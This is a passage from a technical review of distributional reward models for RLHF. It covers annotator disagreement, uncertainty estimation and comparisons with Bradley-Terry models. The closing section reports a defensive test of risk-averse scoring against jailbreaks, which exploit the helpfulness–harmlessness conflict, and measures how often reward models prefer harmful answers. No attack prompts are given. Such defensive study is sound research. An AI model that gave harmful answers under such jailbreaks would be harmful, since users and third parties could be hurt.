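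The requirement about features matters for populations 1 and 2. Suppose a taste for long tax answers and a taste for long cooking answers are separate weights. No single question involves both, so best-of-three choices would show how people divide on each topic but not whether those who prefer long tax answers also prefer long cooking answers. The theorem can link tastes only when some responses vary in both features at once. Otherwise, the developer still has to ask the same person about both topics.

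Another way to learn a person's weights is to collect many two-way choices from that person. With the linear model, this takes at least as many different comparisons as there are features, which is realistic for five features but not for the thousands inside a language model.

Chidambaram and colleagues find groups by adapting expectation–maximisation, a standard way to sort data into unknown types. The developer picks a number of types and starts with one copy of the language model for each. The algorithm calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, based on how well each copy predicts that annotator's votes. It then retrains every copy, giving more weight to the votes of likely members, and repeats both steps. Suppose two types are equally common, and one copy gives each of an annotator's votes a probability of 0.8 while the other gives each a probability of 0.4. The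 annotator has a 67% chance of belonging to the first copy's type after one vote and an 89% chance after three, so having a few votes linked to each person makes the sorting much more certain.

They tested the algorithm on three invented personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each simulated annotator made only one choice.

| Training | Opposite 1 | Opposite 2 | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
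| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types found from two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types found from three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The figures show how often the best of the resulting models predicted each personality's preferences correctly. Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. But most of the gap between these models and those trained with the true types remained, and accuracy for the third personality fell slightly. The theorem guarantees the right answer with unlimited data, but a real dataset may be far too small to get close to that answer.

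The algorithm also improved accuracy little in a test based on opinion polls from four countries, where each simulated person answered 32 two-choice questions. It beat a single model by about 3 points for Britain and 1 for Pakistan, and did slightly worse than the single model for Indonesia and Mexico. Sorting people into types is useful only if the types disagree often enough.

### From a spread to a group

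These results suggest a sequence of steps for a developer who has only anonymous comparisons. The sequence is an inference from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested it from start to finish.

The developer would train a distributional reward model on the existing votes and use the spread to choose which pairs to relabel. Many of the chosen pairs would be false alarms, but relabeling a few dozen pairs is cheap enough to tolerate that. The developer should also add some randomly chosen pairs, because the selected pairs alone would exaggerate how often people disagree.

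In the new round, the same people should judge all the selected pairs, each identified by a permanent code. For example, 100 annotators who each judge 30 pairs provide 3,000 judgements, the same number as four annotators on each of 750 pairs, but only the first design reliably shows which disagreements are correlated. If annotators in the tax and cooking example follow their tastes 80% of the time, 68% of them would choose the long answer both times or the short answer both times in population 1, compared with 32% in population 2. With 100 annotators, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so the two populations are easy to tell apart, which they would not be with only four.

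Some of the questions should appear twice, to separate stable disagreement from noise. Saravanan and colleagues also suggest collecting repeats on a smaller subset and keeping anonymous votes as the main source of data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* is also somewhat encouraging, because it finds that even minimal information about annotators can improve training.

The developer could then fit VPL or the expectation–maximisation method to the linked votes. Once the developer has a rough model of the groups, it is a better guide to choosing later questions than the spread. A pair that divides people at random has a wide spread, but the answers don't help identify anyone's group. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues selected the questions whose answers would reveal most about z, and reached the same performance with half as many questions.

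Finally, the developer should hold back some of each annotator's votes, including all votes on a few topics, and check whether the groups predict them better than a single reward model does. If the groups predict votes only on the topics used to find them, that would support Halpern and colleagues' view that preferences depend on context, and training a separate chatbot for each group would be a mistake.

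## Is a wide spread disagreement or lack of data?

Choosing pairs to relabel by their spread assumes that a wide spread comes from disagreement among annotators, but it can also come from a shortage of training data. Collecting more votes on the Pell Grant response, which 20% of users prefer to the alternative, would show the difference. The standard error of the estimated share is about 13 percentage points after 10 votes and 0.4 points after 10,000. With unlimited votes it would vanish, but the users would still be split 80–20.

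Uncertainty about the share is epistemic. The variation that remains once the share is known is called aleatoric uncertainty, and in preference data it includes stable disagreement as well as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed DPL to capture only aleatoric uncertainty, and they note that even infinite data need not shrink its distributions to single scores. Infinite comparisons would still leave the unit of the spread undetermined. Fang and colleagues prove that if the labels for their two quality bars also become unlimited, the errors in both the mean and the standard deviation go to zero, provided that people's scores follow a normal distribution.

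Suppose a reward model gives wide spreads to answers about tenancy law. If the training set contains few comparisons of such answers, the developer should buy more of them. If it contains thousands, and tenants and landlords want different answers, more comparisons would only measure the split more precisely. Someone then has to decide whose preferences count, or whether different users should get different answers. Mistaking disagreement for a lack of data wastes money on labels. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because the developer might design a policy around a controversy that doesn't exist.

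### Why one network can mix them up

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, gives the standard way to divide the total. Let Y be 1 if a beats b and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the parameters of a model that fits the data. Then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ])

The first term is epistemic and measures how much the predictions of plausible models differ. The second is aleatoric and measures how unpredictable the vote would be if we knew which model was right. In this example, four models fit the data equally well:

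| | Predicted chance that a wins | Average | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar topic | 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Familiar but disputed topic | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The average prediction and the total variance (0.25) are the same in both rows, so only a comparison between models can distinguish the topics. A single distributional reward model has one set of parameters, so it provides no such comparison. Its variance output is supposed to represent only aleatoric variance, but training also increases it to cover anything the network fails to predict.

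Suppose raters score answers to multiplication problems, every rater gives a correct answer a 4 and a wrong one a 0, and half of the answers in the training data are correct. A network that can't multiply does best by predicting a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for every answer. That spread is as wide as if half of the raters had given each answer a 4 and half had given it a 0, although the raters agree completely. The information that determines the score is in the text, so it isn't hidden context, and a network that learned to multiply would reduce the spread to zero.

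The spread can also be too narrow. The training loss doesn't measure errors on kinds of response that never appear in the data, so the predicted variance for them is an extrapolation. It may be small where the model is least reliable.

### Estimating what a model has not learned

The most common estimator is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately from different random starting points. If K models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, with average r̄, the epistemic uncertainty is their standard deviation:

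u = √( Σ_k (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

The spread of the models' scores, u, is 0.2 for scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and 1 for scores of 0, 1 and 2. The models should converge on similar scores where training data are plentiful, but their random starting points have more influence where data are scarce.

The reward scale has no fixed zero, which causes trouble here too. Suppose three models score responses a and b at 1 and 0, at 6 and 5, and at −4 and −5. All three predict that a wins 73% of the time, yet u for a is 5. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty during training that keeps scores centred on zero, a step the paper says others often overlook. A second penalty keeps each model close to its own random starting point so that the models don't become identical, which would make u always zero.

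A Bayesian output layer needs only one network. The developer freezes a language model, uses it to turn each response into a list of features z, and treats the weights that convert features into a score as uncertain. The standard deviation of the score is then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ (z_winner − z_loser)(z_winner − z_loser)ᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the training comparisons and λ is a small constant. With a single feature, a response whose z is 1, and comparisons in which the two responses differ by 1, u is about 0.1 after 100 comparisons and 0.01 after 10,000. Swapping a winner and a loser leaves H unchanged, so u depends on which responses annotators compared and not on how they voted. (The full formula also weights each comparison by its predicted closeness. *RewardUQ* leaves the weights out to save computation.)

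Dropout, the third method, randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers normally use it only in training, but if they leave it on and score the same response 20 times, they can use the standard deviation of the scores as u.

*RewardUQ* compares four versions of these methods:

- 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- 8 sets of LoRA weights, which adapt all layers of the language model
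- dropout in a language model trained with DPO
- a Bayesian output layer

The language models were either Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a designated better response.

Each method gives a response an interval around its score, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main measure rewards confidence when the prediction is right and penalises it when the prediction is wrong:

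score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. For example, a model might make 80 right predictions, 60 of them confident, and 20 wrong ones, 5 of them confident. Its score would be 0.58.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback, one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen improved a lot when they started from a Skywork reward model, but did worse than the other two methods when they started from ordinary Qwen 3. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

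These results can help someone choose an estimator of ignorance, but they reveal little about disagreement. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one true reward and that the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for all the randomness in the votes. It doesn't include a mean-and-variance model.

Its definition of confidence also conflates uncertainty about the scores with closeness between them. If two responses score 1.00 and 1.01 and each interval extends 0.1 either way, the intervals overlap and the prediction counts as unconfident. But those intervals put the second response's chance of winning between 45% and 55%, which is a precise estimate of a nearly even split.

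### Two models that aim at both

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) combine the two estimates in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Their model learns from the ratings in HelpSteer2 to output a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The sum of the attributes' variances is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble of three such models provides two more measures. One is the largest gap between the scores any two models give a response, meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. The other is the largest spread any single model gives it, meant to capture both kinds. This last measure doesn't compare the models' scores, so three models with narrow distributions in very different places would have a large gap but a small maximum spread.

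The loss decides whether the spread means anything. Lou and colleagues tried two. Maximum likelihood widens the distribution until it covers the ratings. The alternative draws a random score from the distribution and minimises its squared distance from the rating R, which on average equals

(μ − R)² + σ²

Reducing σ lowers this loss whatever the ratings are. In practice, σ shrank to about 0.01, so the researchers used the maximum-likelihood version to study uncertainty.

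The standard release of HelpSteer2 contains little disagreement for a reward model to learn from. It leaves out the most divisive responses and gives one aggregated rating per attribute. A model trained on it therefore has to learn the spread from similar responses with different ratings, as Dorka's quantile model does.

Lou and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar material by giving it multiplication problems with random numbers, because language models are bad at arithmetic. The single model's distributions were much wider for these than for responses from HelpSteer2, and both ensemble measures rose too. The appendix lists only three examples of each kind. All three products are correct (233 × 6,124 is 1,426,892), so people would have no reason to disagree about them. The test is tiny, but it's direct evidence that a variance output meant to capture disagreement also grows when the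 material is unfamiliar. The ensemble didn't distinguish disagreement from unfamiliarity, since every measure moved in the same direction.

The comparison also favours the model because the HelpSteer2 responses came from its training data and the researchers chose ones with consistent scores. Testing familiar responses that people disagree about would have shown whether the gap between models stays small when only the spread should be large.

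Lou and colleagues also found, on 2,000 held-out prompts, that accuracy improved when they discarded uncertain predictions. This would happen whether the uncertainty came from disagreement or lack of data. If annotators split 60/40 between two responses, even a perfect model matches a randomly chosen annotator only 60% of the time.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues took another route in their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model of 2025. It learns a distribution for each response from ordinary comparisons and measures uncertainty by how much the distributions overlap. The measure of overlap is the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

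BC(a, b) = ∫ √(p_a(s) · p_b(s)) ds

Here p_a(s) and p_b(s) are the probability densities of score s for the two responses. The coefficient is 0 if the distributions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. For two normal distributions it equals

√(2σ_aσ_b / (σ_a² + σ_b²)) · exp(−(μ_a − μ_b)² / (4(σ_a² + σ_b²)))

For two distributions with means of 1 and 0, the coefficient is 0.61 if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 0.97 if both are 2. It stays the same when all the distributions are shifted or rescaled together, which is an advantage over a raw variance, because rescaling changes the variance.

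But the coefficient also rises when two responses are equally good, however certain their scores are. Suppose a response's uncertainty is its average overlap with its rivals, and each rival has a standard deviation of 0.5. Compare two responses that both have a mean of 0:

| | Rivals with means −1, 0, 1 | Rivals with means from −3 to 3, one apart |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds it average (σ = 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.36 |
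| It divides people (σ = 2) | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The uncontroversial response counts as the more uncertain one when compared with responses of similar quality. The ranking reverses only when the responses being compared differ a lot in quality. The overlap depends only on one network's means and standard deviations, so it can't show whether a wide distribution came from disagreement among annotators or from missing data.

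### Tests on real disagreement

The closest tests come from outside reward modelling. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) uses photographs of faces whose expressions were each labelled by several people. The labellers' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.59 with the epistemic estimate. The epistemic estimate also detected strongly disputed faces almost as well as the aleatoric one, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.90. So a high epistemic estimate doesn't rule out disagreement.

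We can expect some overlap because win rates are estimated less precisely when votes are evenly split. With 100 votes on a pair, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points at an even split and 3 points at 90–10. Models trained on different samples of votes will therefore tend to give more varied win rates where people disagree.

Older work on images found the same entanglement. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) reports that the two estimates influence each other in trained networks, contrary to their definitions. Ensembles separated them best, while Flipout put nearly all the uncertainty into the aleatoric part. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), almost every method's estimates had a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with people's disagreement about image labels. The exception was the Mahalanobis method, whose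 estimates reflected epistemic uncertainty and had no correlation with disagreement, so it works well alongside a separate estimate of disagreement. The Bayesian output layer in *RewardUQ* might serve the same purpose for reward models, because its unweighted version also ignores how people voted.

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric estimate correlated more strongly with annotators' disagreement when the model trained on labels that recorded it (0.79) than when the model had to infer a variance without them (0.52). The epistemic estimate hardly changed. This suggests training a reward model's spread on several annotators' judgements of each response and estimating uncertainty from lack of data separately.

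*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) separates uncertainty due to lack of data, which it estimates with an ensemble, from disagreement, which it estimates from the variance of several annotators' ratings. However, the three annotators are simulated, and the tasks are grid worlds and simulated robots. Artificial noise, whether in simulated ratings or randomly flipped labels, is a weak substitute for disagreement because it doesn't come from a group of users.

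A proper test on preference data would need response pairs on familiar and unfamiliar topics, with some pairs of each kind that annotators agree on and some that they dispute. Neither Lou and colleagues nor *RewardUQ* ran such a test, but MultiPref and HelpSteer2 now contain the individual judgements it requires. A developer could make a topic unfamiliar by removing all its prompts from the training data. A good measure of disagreement would then be high for disputed pairs whether or not the topic was familiar, and a good measure of ignorance would be high for pairs on unfamiliar topics even when annotators agreed.

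A developer interested in only one topic can imitate the thought experiment with existing data by training the model several times, with a quarter, half and all of the comparisons on that topic, and keeping everything else the same. The unit of σ can change between runs, so the developer should measure the topic's spread relative to that of other topics. If this relative spread keeps falling as comparisons are added, at least part of it came from a lack of data, and more labels of the same kind are worth buying.

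## Do distributional models predict preferences better than Bradley-Terry models?

In published comparisons, the mean scores of distributional reward models mostly don't predict people's choices better than Bradley-Terry scores do. The two kinds of model do about equally well when they learn from the same votes, and the larger differences seem to come from the training data. Better predictions would be a reason to use a distributional model even for a developer with no interest in disagreement.

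### How the means could help

In theory, the means of a distributional model can give a better ranking than a Bradley-Terry model. In the three-alternative case from earlier, a Bradley-Terry model ranks b first. A mean-and-variance model could fit all three win rates with a mean of 2.62 and a standard deviation of 10 for alternative a, and means of 0.18 and 0 for b and c, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its means would then rank a first, as expected utility does.

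| | True win rates | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 60% | 46% | 60% |
| a beats c | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| b beats c | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 63% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.209 | 0.190 |

Accuracy is the share of votes that go to the higher-scoring response. Disagreement limits it to 70% here.

The Brier score is the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. If a response wins 70% of its votes, a prediction of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.21 and a prediction of 95% gets 0.27, although both have the same accuracy because they pick the same winner. The second prediction is badly calibrated, which means that the predicted probability doesn't match how often the response wins.

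The example needs the spread for *a* to be 100 times as wide as the others. With equal spreads, the two models would make almost the same predictions. Any gain on real data therefore depends on how unequal the spreads are, and on whether the network can learn them.

### Models trained on the same votes

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against every annotator's label on 500 test pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels reached 66.3%. The mean-and-variance model reached only 53.3% with the original DPL loss, barely better than chance, but 66.4% when trained on all labels with the KL loss. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding accuracies were 68.3%, 57.4% and 68.4%. The rating classifier, which was best at finding divisive pairs, reached 65.9%. These figures have a sampling error of 1 to 2 percentage points, so only the model with the original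 DPL loss is clearly different from the others.

That failure probably isn't inherent in the method. The original loss doesn't use the strength of preferences, but neither does Bradley-Terry training. One possible cause is that the means change slowly during training once the spreads are wide, because the loss depends on the difference in means divided by the combined spread.

Fang and colleagues used soft labels and nearly the same loss to train a plain mean-and-variance model, which did not have this problem. They tested it on RewardBench and PPE. For PPE, Frick, Li and colleagues gathered 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena (*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*). The table gives accuracy in eight of Fang and colleagues' comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same soft labels. HelpSteer3 is a successor to HelpSteer2.

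| Training data and model size | RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | RewardBench, mean and variance | PPE, Bradley-Terry | PPE, mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 44.7 | 48.1 | 55.6 | 56.8 |
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6 | 78.3 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2 | 68.7 | 57.3 | 56.3 |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1 | 88.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
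| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1 | 65.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4 | 78.7 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 71.3 | 70.6 | 57.5 | 57.8 |

On RewardBench, the mean-and-variance model scores higher than the Bradley-Terry model in four rows and lower in four. On PPE, it scores 0.3 points lower on average. It did better in both tests of 8-billion-parameter models, which might mean that larger networks learn the spread more reliably, but two tests are too few to tell. MultiPref's roughly 8,000 pairs may be too few for the smallest models, since both 1-billion-parameter models in the first row scored below 50% on RewardBench.

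According to Fang and colleagues, Evan Frick's 2025 thesis at the University of California, Berkeley also found that the two kinds of model performed similarly.

### Soft labels and calibration

A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement to some extent if it learns from soft labels. If 75% of annotators choose response a, the loss is lowest when a scores 1.1 higher than the other response. If the model is trained only on the majority's label, a larger gap always lowers the loss on that pair, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or conflicting labels on similar pairs stop it.

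Training on soft labels instead of majority labels affects calibration more than accuracy. Fang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and tested them on PPE. The model trained on soft labels had an accuracy of 60.4% and a Brier score of 0.234. The one trained on majority labels was almost as accurate, at 59.9%, but its Brier score was 0.275, which is worse than predicting 50% every time. Soft labels don't always help, though. Among models of the same size trained on HelpSteer2, the one with majority labels had the better Brier score on PPE (0.235 against 0.248).

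Adding a learned variance made little difference to the Brier score on PPE. Across the eight comparisons in the table, the mean-and-variance model scored better than the soft-label Bradley-Terry model in six, by at most 0.003, and worse in two, by 0.006 and 0.022. PPE is the more useful benchmark here because RewardBench scores models against designated answers, so a model gets a worse score for correctly predicting that people would disagree.

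Zhang and colleagues observed a drawback of soft labels when they trained a Bradley-Terry model on every annotator's vote, which is equivalent to using soft labels when no votes are ties. The model became less confident where annotators agreed as well as where they didn't. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, its average confidence in the response it favoured was 67%, compared with 79% for the model trained on majority labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 58% and 66%. In both cases, the gap between the two responses' scores roughly halved. The model's scores still didn't help distinguish disputed pairs from ties.

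A small reward gap also does little to protect the minority's preferred response from a strong optimiser. With the penalty β at 0.1, the gap from a 60–40 vote multiplies the odds of the more popular response by 58, so the other response nearly disappears.

### Extra labels from stronger models

Fang and colleagues got their best results from the version with two quality bars. After training on MultiPref, their 3-billion-parameter anchored models scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the plain mean-and-variance model and 71.7% for Bradley-Terry.

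The labels for the bars came from models that were already good at RewardBench. The Skywork reward model scores 93.1% by itself, and the two DeepSeek models score 86.1% and 81.7%. None of the Bradley-Terry models received these labels, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a better-defined variance from the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

The missing control would be easy to run. A Bradley-Terry model can predict the chance that a response with reward r passes a bar t as σ(r − t), so developers could add the loss on pass/fail labels to the usual loss on votes. Fang and colleagues mention other methods that give Bradley-Terry models a teacher's scores, but don't compare their own method with them.

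Much of the benefit seems to come from the teacher. Trained on MultiPref with 3 billion parameters, the model anchored by the smaller DeepSeek model scored 8.7 points above Bradley-Terry on RewardBench but 1.1 points below it on PPE, where that DeepSeek model itself reaches only 57.6%. The bars also added little when the votes alone produced a good model. Trained on HelpSteer2 with 8 billion parameters, the anchored models scored between 87.6% and 88.8% on RewardBench, and the plain mean-and-variance model scored 88.2%.

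Still, an anchored model can outperform its teacher. One trained on HelpSteer3 reached 83.8% on RewardBench, about 2 points above the DeepSeek model that labelled its data.

### Ratings and richer distributions

Dorka made a cleaner comparison between the quantile model and ArmoRM, which rates the same 19 attributes and combines the ratings in the same way but gives each attribute a single score. Both models use Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. The quantile model scored 91.2 on RewardBench and ArmoRM scored 90.8. FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the quantile model's frozen network, scored 83.6. ArmoRM therefore achieved almost all of the improvement over Bradley-Terry without predicting a distribution. That improvement probably came from the attribute ratings and the additional comparisons used to weight them.

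Wang and colleagues report a larger advantage for diffusion. The table compares the version trained on ratings with several other models on five newer benchmarks, including PPE, which has two scores.

| | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (single score per attribute) | 66.5 | 60.6 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 53.2 | 62.3 |
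| FsfairX (Bradley-Terry) | 62.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 64.3 |
| Quantile model | 70.7 | 57.2 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 72.5 | 62.6 | 64.1 |
| Diffusion model | 65.6 | 62.5 | 63.8 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 66.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (single score) | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 76.9 |

The diffusion model and ArmoRM were trained on the same data and use the same language model to read the text. The comparison with the quantile model isn't fully matched, because the version in the table uses Llama-3.1, while the diffusion model's frozen network is based on Llama-3.

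Even in the matched comparison, the models differ in architecture as well as output. ArmoRM predicts its attributes with linear layers, but the diffusion model uses a transformer with 12 million parameters on top of the frozen network. Testing a network of that size that predicts one score per attribute would show how much of the 3.9-point gain comes from modelling a distribution. This matters because the diffusion model needs many samples to do well. On RewardBench 2, it scores 56.5 with one sample per response and 65.6 with the average of 32. The higher score is still slightly below ArmoRM's, even though Wang and colleagues tuned their settings on that benchmark.

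The diffusion model's lead also depends heavily on RMB. Without it, the averages are 64.7 for the quantile model, 63.9 for the diffusion model, 63.1 for FsfairX and 61.9 for ArmoRM. The RMB scores may not be comparable. RMB has one part with pairs and another in which the reward model picks the best of several responses. The diffusion model's 78.0 covers only the pairs, but Wang and colleagues took many of the other models' scores from an earlier paper, and those may cover both parts. On the second part, the diffusion model averages 63.8 and ArmoRM 56.7. If the other models' scores do cover both parts, the diffusion model's comparable RMB score is about 71 and its overall average is 65.0.

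### Training data make a larger difference

Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model that gives each response one number, beats the diffusion model by 10.7 points. Its training data contained tens of millions of preference pairs, compared with 569,000 rated examples for the diffusion model. An earlier single-score Skywork model of the same size averages 64.8, so changing the data and the underlying language model raised the average by about 12 points without changing the form of the output.

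Skywork-Reward-V2 also starts from a newer language model, so this comparison isn't controlled. The diffusion model's ablations hold more constant. Wang and colleagues trained one version on 240,000 examples with ratings of five attributes and another on 284,000 examples covering all 19. The first scored 54.6 on RewardBench 2 and the second 63.9. With the same kind of output, broader data raised the score by 9.3 points, more than twice the average gain over ArmoRM. Quantity alone mattered less at this scale, since halving the full dataset lowered the average only from 66.2 to 65.1.

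A developer who wants more accurate rankings should therefore probably spend on data before changing the output layer. It's possible to do both, but nobody seems to have trained a distributional model on a dataset as large as Skywork's.

### Language models trained on the mean reward

A reward model that ranks existing responses well can still work poorly in training, because training tends to exploit its errors. Fang and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using a larger published reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human judges.

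When the reward models were used only to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the plain mean-and-variance model and both Bradley-Terry models performed similarly. In training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, results quickly deteriorated for the mean-and-variance model and for Bradley-Terry with majority labels. The anchored models stayed stable and did best in both tests.

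The scale of the scores might explain some of this difference. Picking the best of several responses uses only the order of their scores, but PPO also uses the size of the gaps, so multiplying every score by 3 has the same effect as dividing the penalty β by 3. Majority labels enlarge the gaps, and votes don't fix the scale of a mean-and-variance model, though quality bars do. The model trained on majority labels and the mean-and-variance model trained on votes may therefore both have pushed the language model harder at the same β. Tuning β separately for each reward model would show how much of the difference remains.

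Wang and colleagues also ran PPO on an 8-billion-parameter language model, using the diffusion model's mean score as the reward. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers, the starting model scored 59.4. Training raised this to 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX and 74.8 with the diffusion model. On Arena-Hard v2, which is harder, all scores were between 1.0 and 2.0, too low to be very informative. The diffusion model's advantage over FsfairX on MT-Bench is small, and the same doubt about score units applies. FsfairX also produced a better language model than ArmoRM despite scoring 7 points lower on RewardBench, so benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict training results.

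LMArena checked the PPE benchmark with a method that would avoid the problem of units. For each of nine reward models, the researchers took the responses it rated highest on 8,000 prompts and used them to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. They then put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 human votes. Running this test on a distributional model and a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same preferences would directly test which one better predicts average human preference.

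On the present evidence, these models are enough for the following tasks:

| Task | Model that suffices | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses or picking the best of several | Bradley-Terry | Accuracy is about equal when the votes are the same |
| Predicting how many people will choose each response | Bradley-Terry with soft labels | A learned variance rarely improves the Brier score by more than 0.003 |
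| Training a language model on average reward | Bradley-Terry with soft labels and a well-tuned β | The plain mean-and-variance model deteriorated in PPO, and the diffusion model's gain was small |
| Reaching the highest accuracy | A single-score model with large, broad training data | Skywork-Reward-V2 leads by more than 10 points |
| Telling a disputed pair from a tie | A distributional model trained on several people's labels | Gaps between single scores do no better than chance |
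| Ranking responses whose spreads differ enormously | Possibly a mean-and-variance model | A constructed example, with no clear gain on real data |

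## What happens when systems avoid responses with a wide spread?

If the means of distributional models rank responses no better than Bradley-Terry scores do, any improvement in ranking has to come from using the spread. The usual proposal is risk-averse scoring, which ranks responses by a low quantile of their scores or by the mean minus a penalty for spread.

For a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is μ − 2.326σ. Suppose response a has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and response b has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Response a has the higher mean, but the 1% quantiles are

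a: 1 − 2.326 × 2 = −3.65

b: 0.5 − 2.326 × 0.5 = −0.66

so risk-averse scoring picks b. The rule doesn't have to be this strict to reverse the choice, because b has the higher score at every quantile below 37%.

There are two reasons to use such a rule. If the spread comes from disagreement, the 1% quantile is roughly the score from the person out of 100 who likes the response least, and the rule protects that person. If the spread comes from a lack of data, the quantile is a pessimistic estimate of an uncertain score, and the rule protects the developer from the model's errors.

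### The jailbreak test

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried risk-averse scoring as a defence against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks exploit a conflict between a chatbot's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. The same conflict is present as hidden context when a reward model is trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so harmful but helpful answers should have a wide spread of scores.

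They started from ChatGPT and Claude responses to jailbreak prompts, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had collected and labelled. They kept the 187 pairs in which one chatbot had responded safely and the other harmfully. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with human annotators on the helpfulness test set of HH-RLHF. The mixed labels are the partly relabelled ones described earlier.

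| Reward model | Labels | Ranked by | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Mixed | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Mixed | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Mixed | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
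| Categorical DPL | Mixed | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Categorical DPL with the 1% quantile did best, making 25 harmful choices compared with the standard model's 47, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement came from risk aversion, not from DPL itself, because both DPL models did worse than the standard model when they ranked responses by mean score. Mean-and-variance DPL with the 1% quantile chose the harmful response in only 9 fewer pairs than the standard model, which could easily be due to chance.

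Risk aversion barely affected helpfulness accuracy, probably because the two responses to an ordinary prompt tend to have similar spreads. But the helpfulness test set consists mostly of harmless requests, so it would be unlikely to show that a model had started to favour refusals of borderline ones.

Selecting the response with the highest low quantile does not always favour the safer one. Suppose a harmful answer scores 4 under the helpfulness labels and −3 under the harmlessness labels, while a refusal scores −1 and 1. The harmful answer has the higher mean (0.5 against 0), but the refusal has the better worst case (−1 against −3), so a low quantile selects the refusal. If the refusal scored −4 under the helpfulness labels instead, the same rule would select the harmful answer. The rule selects the refusal only if the harmful answer scores lower under the harmlessness labels than the refusal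 does under the helpfulness labels.

The test also doesn't include a comparison with a standard model trained on a mixture with more harmlessness labels. Such a model would presumably have a lower jailbreak rate and a lower helpfulness accuracy, and might reach 13% and 66% without predicting a distribution. Developers who know which objective each label followed can also train two separate models and combine their scores. DPL's advantage, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, is that it doesn't need a record of which objective each label followed. That record won't exist if annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

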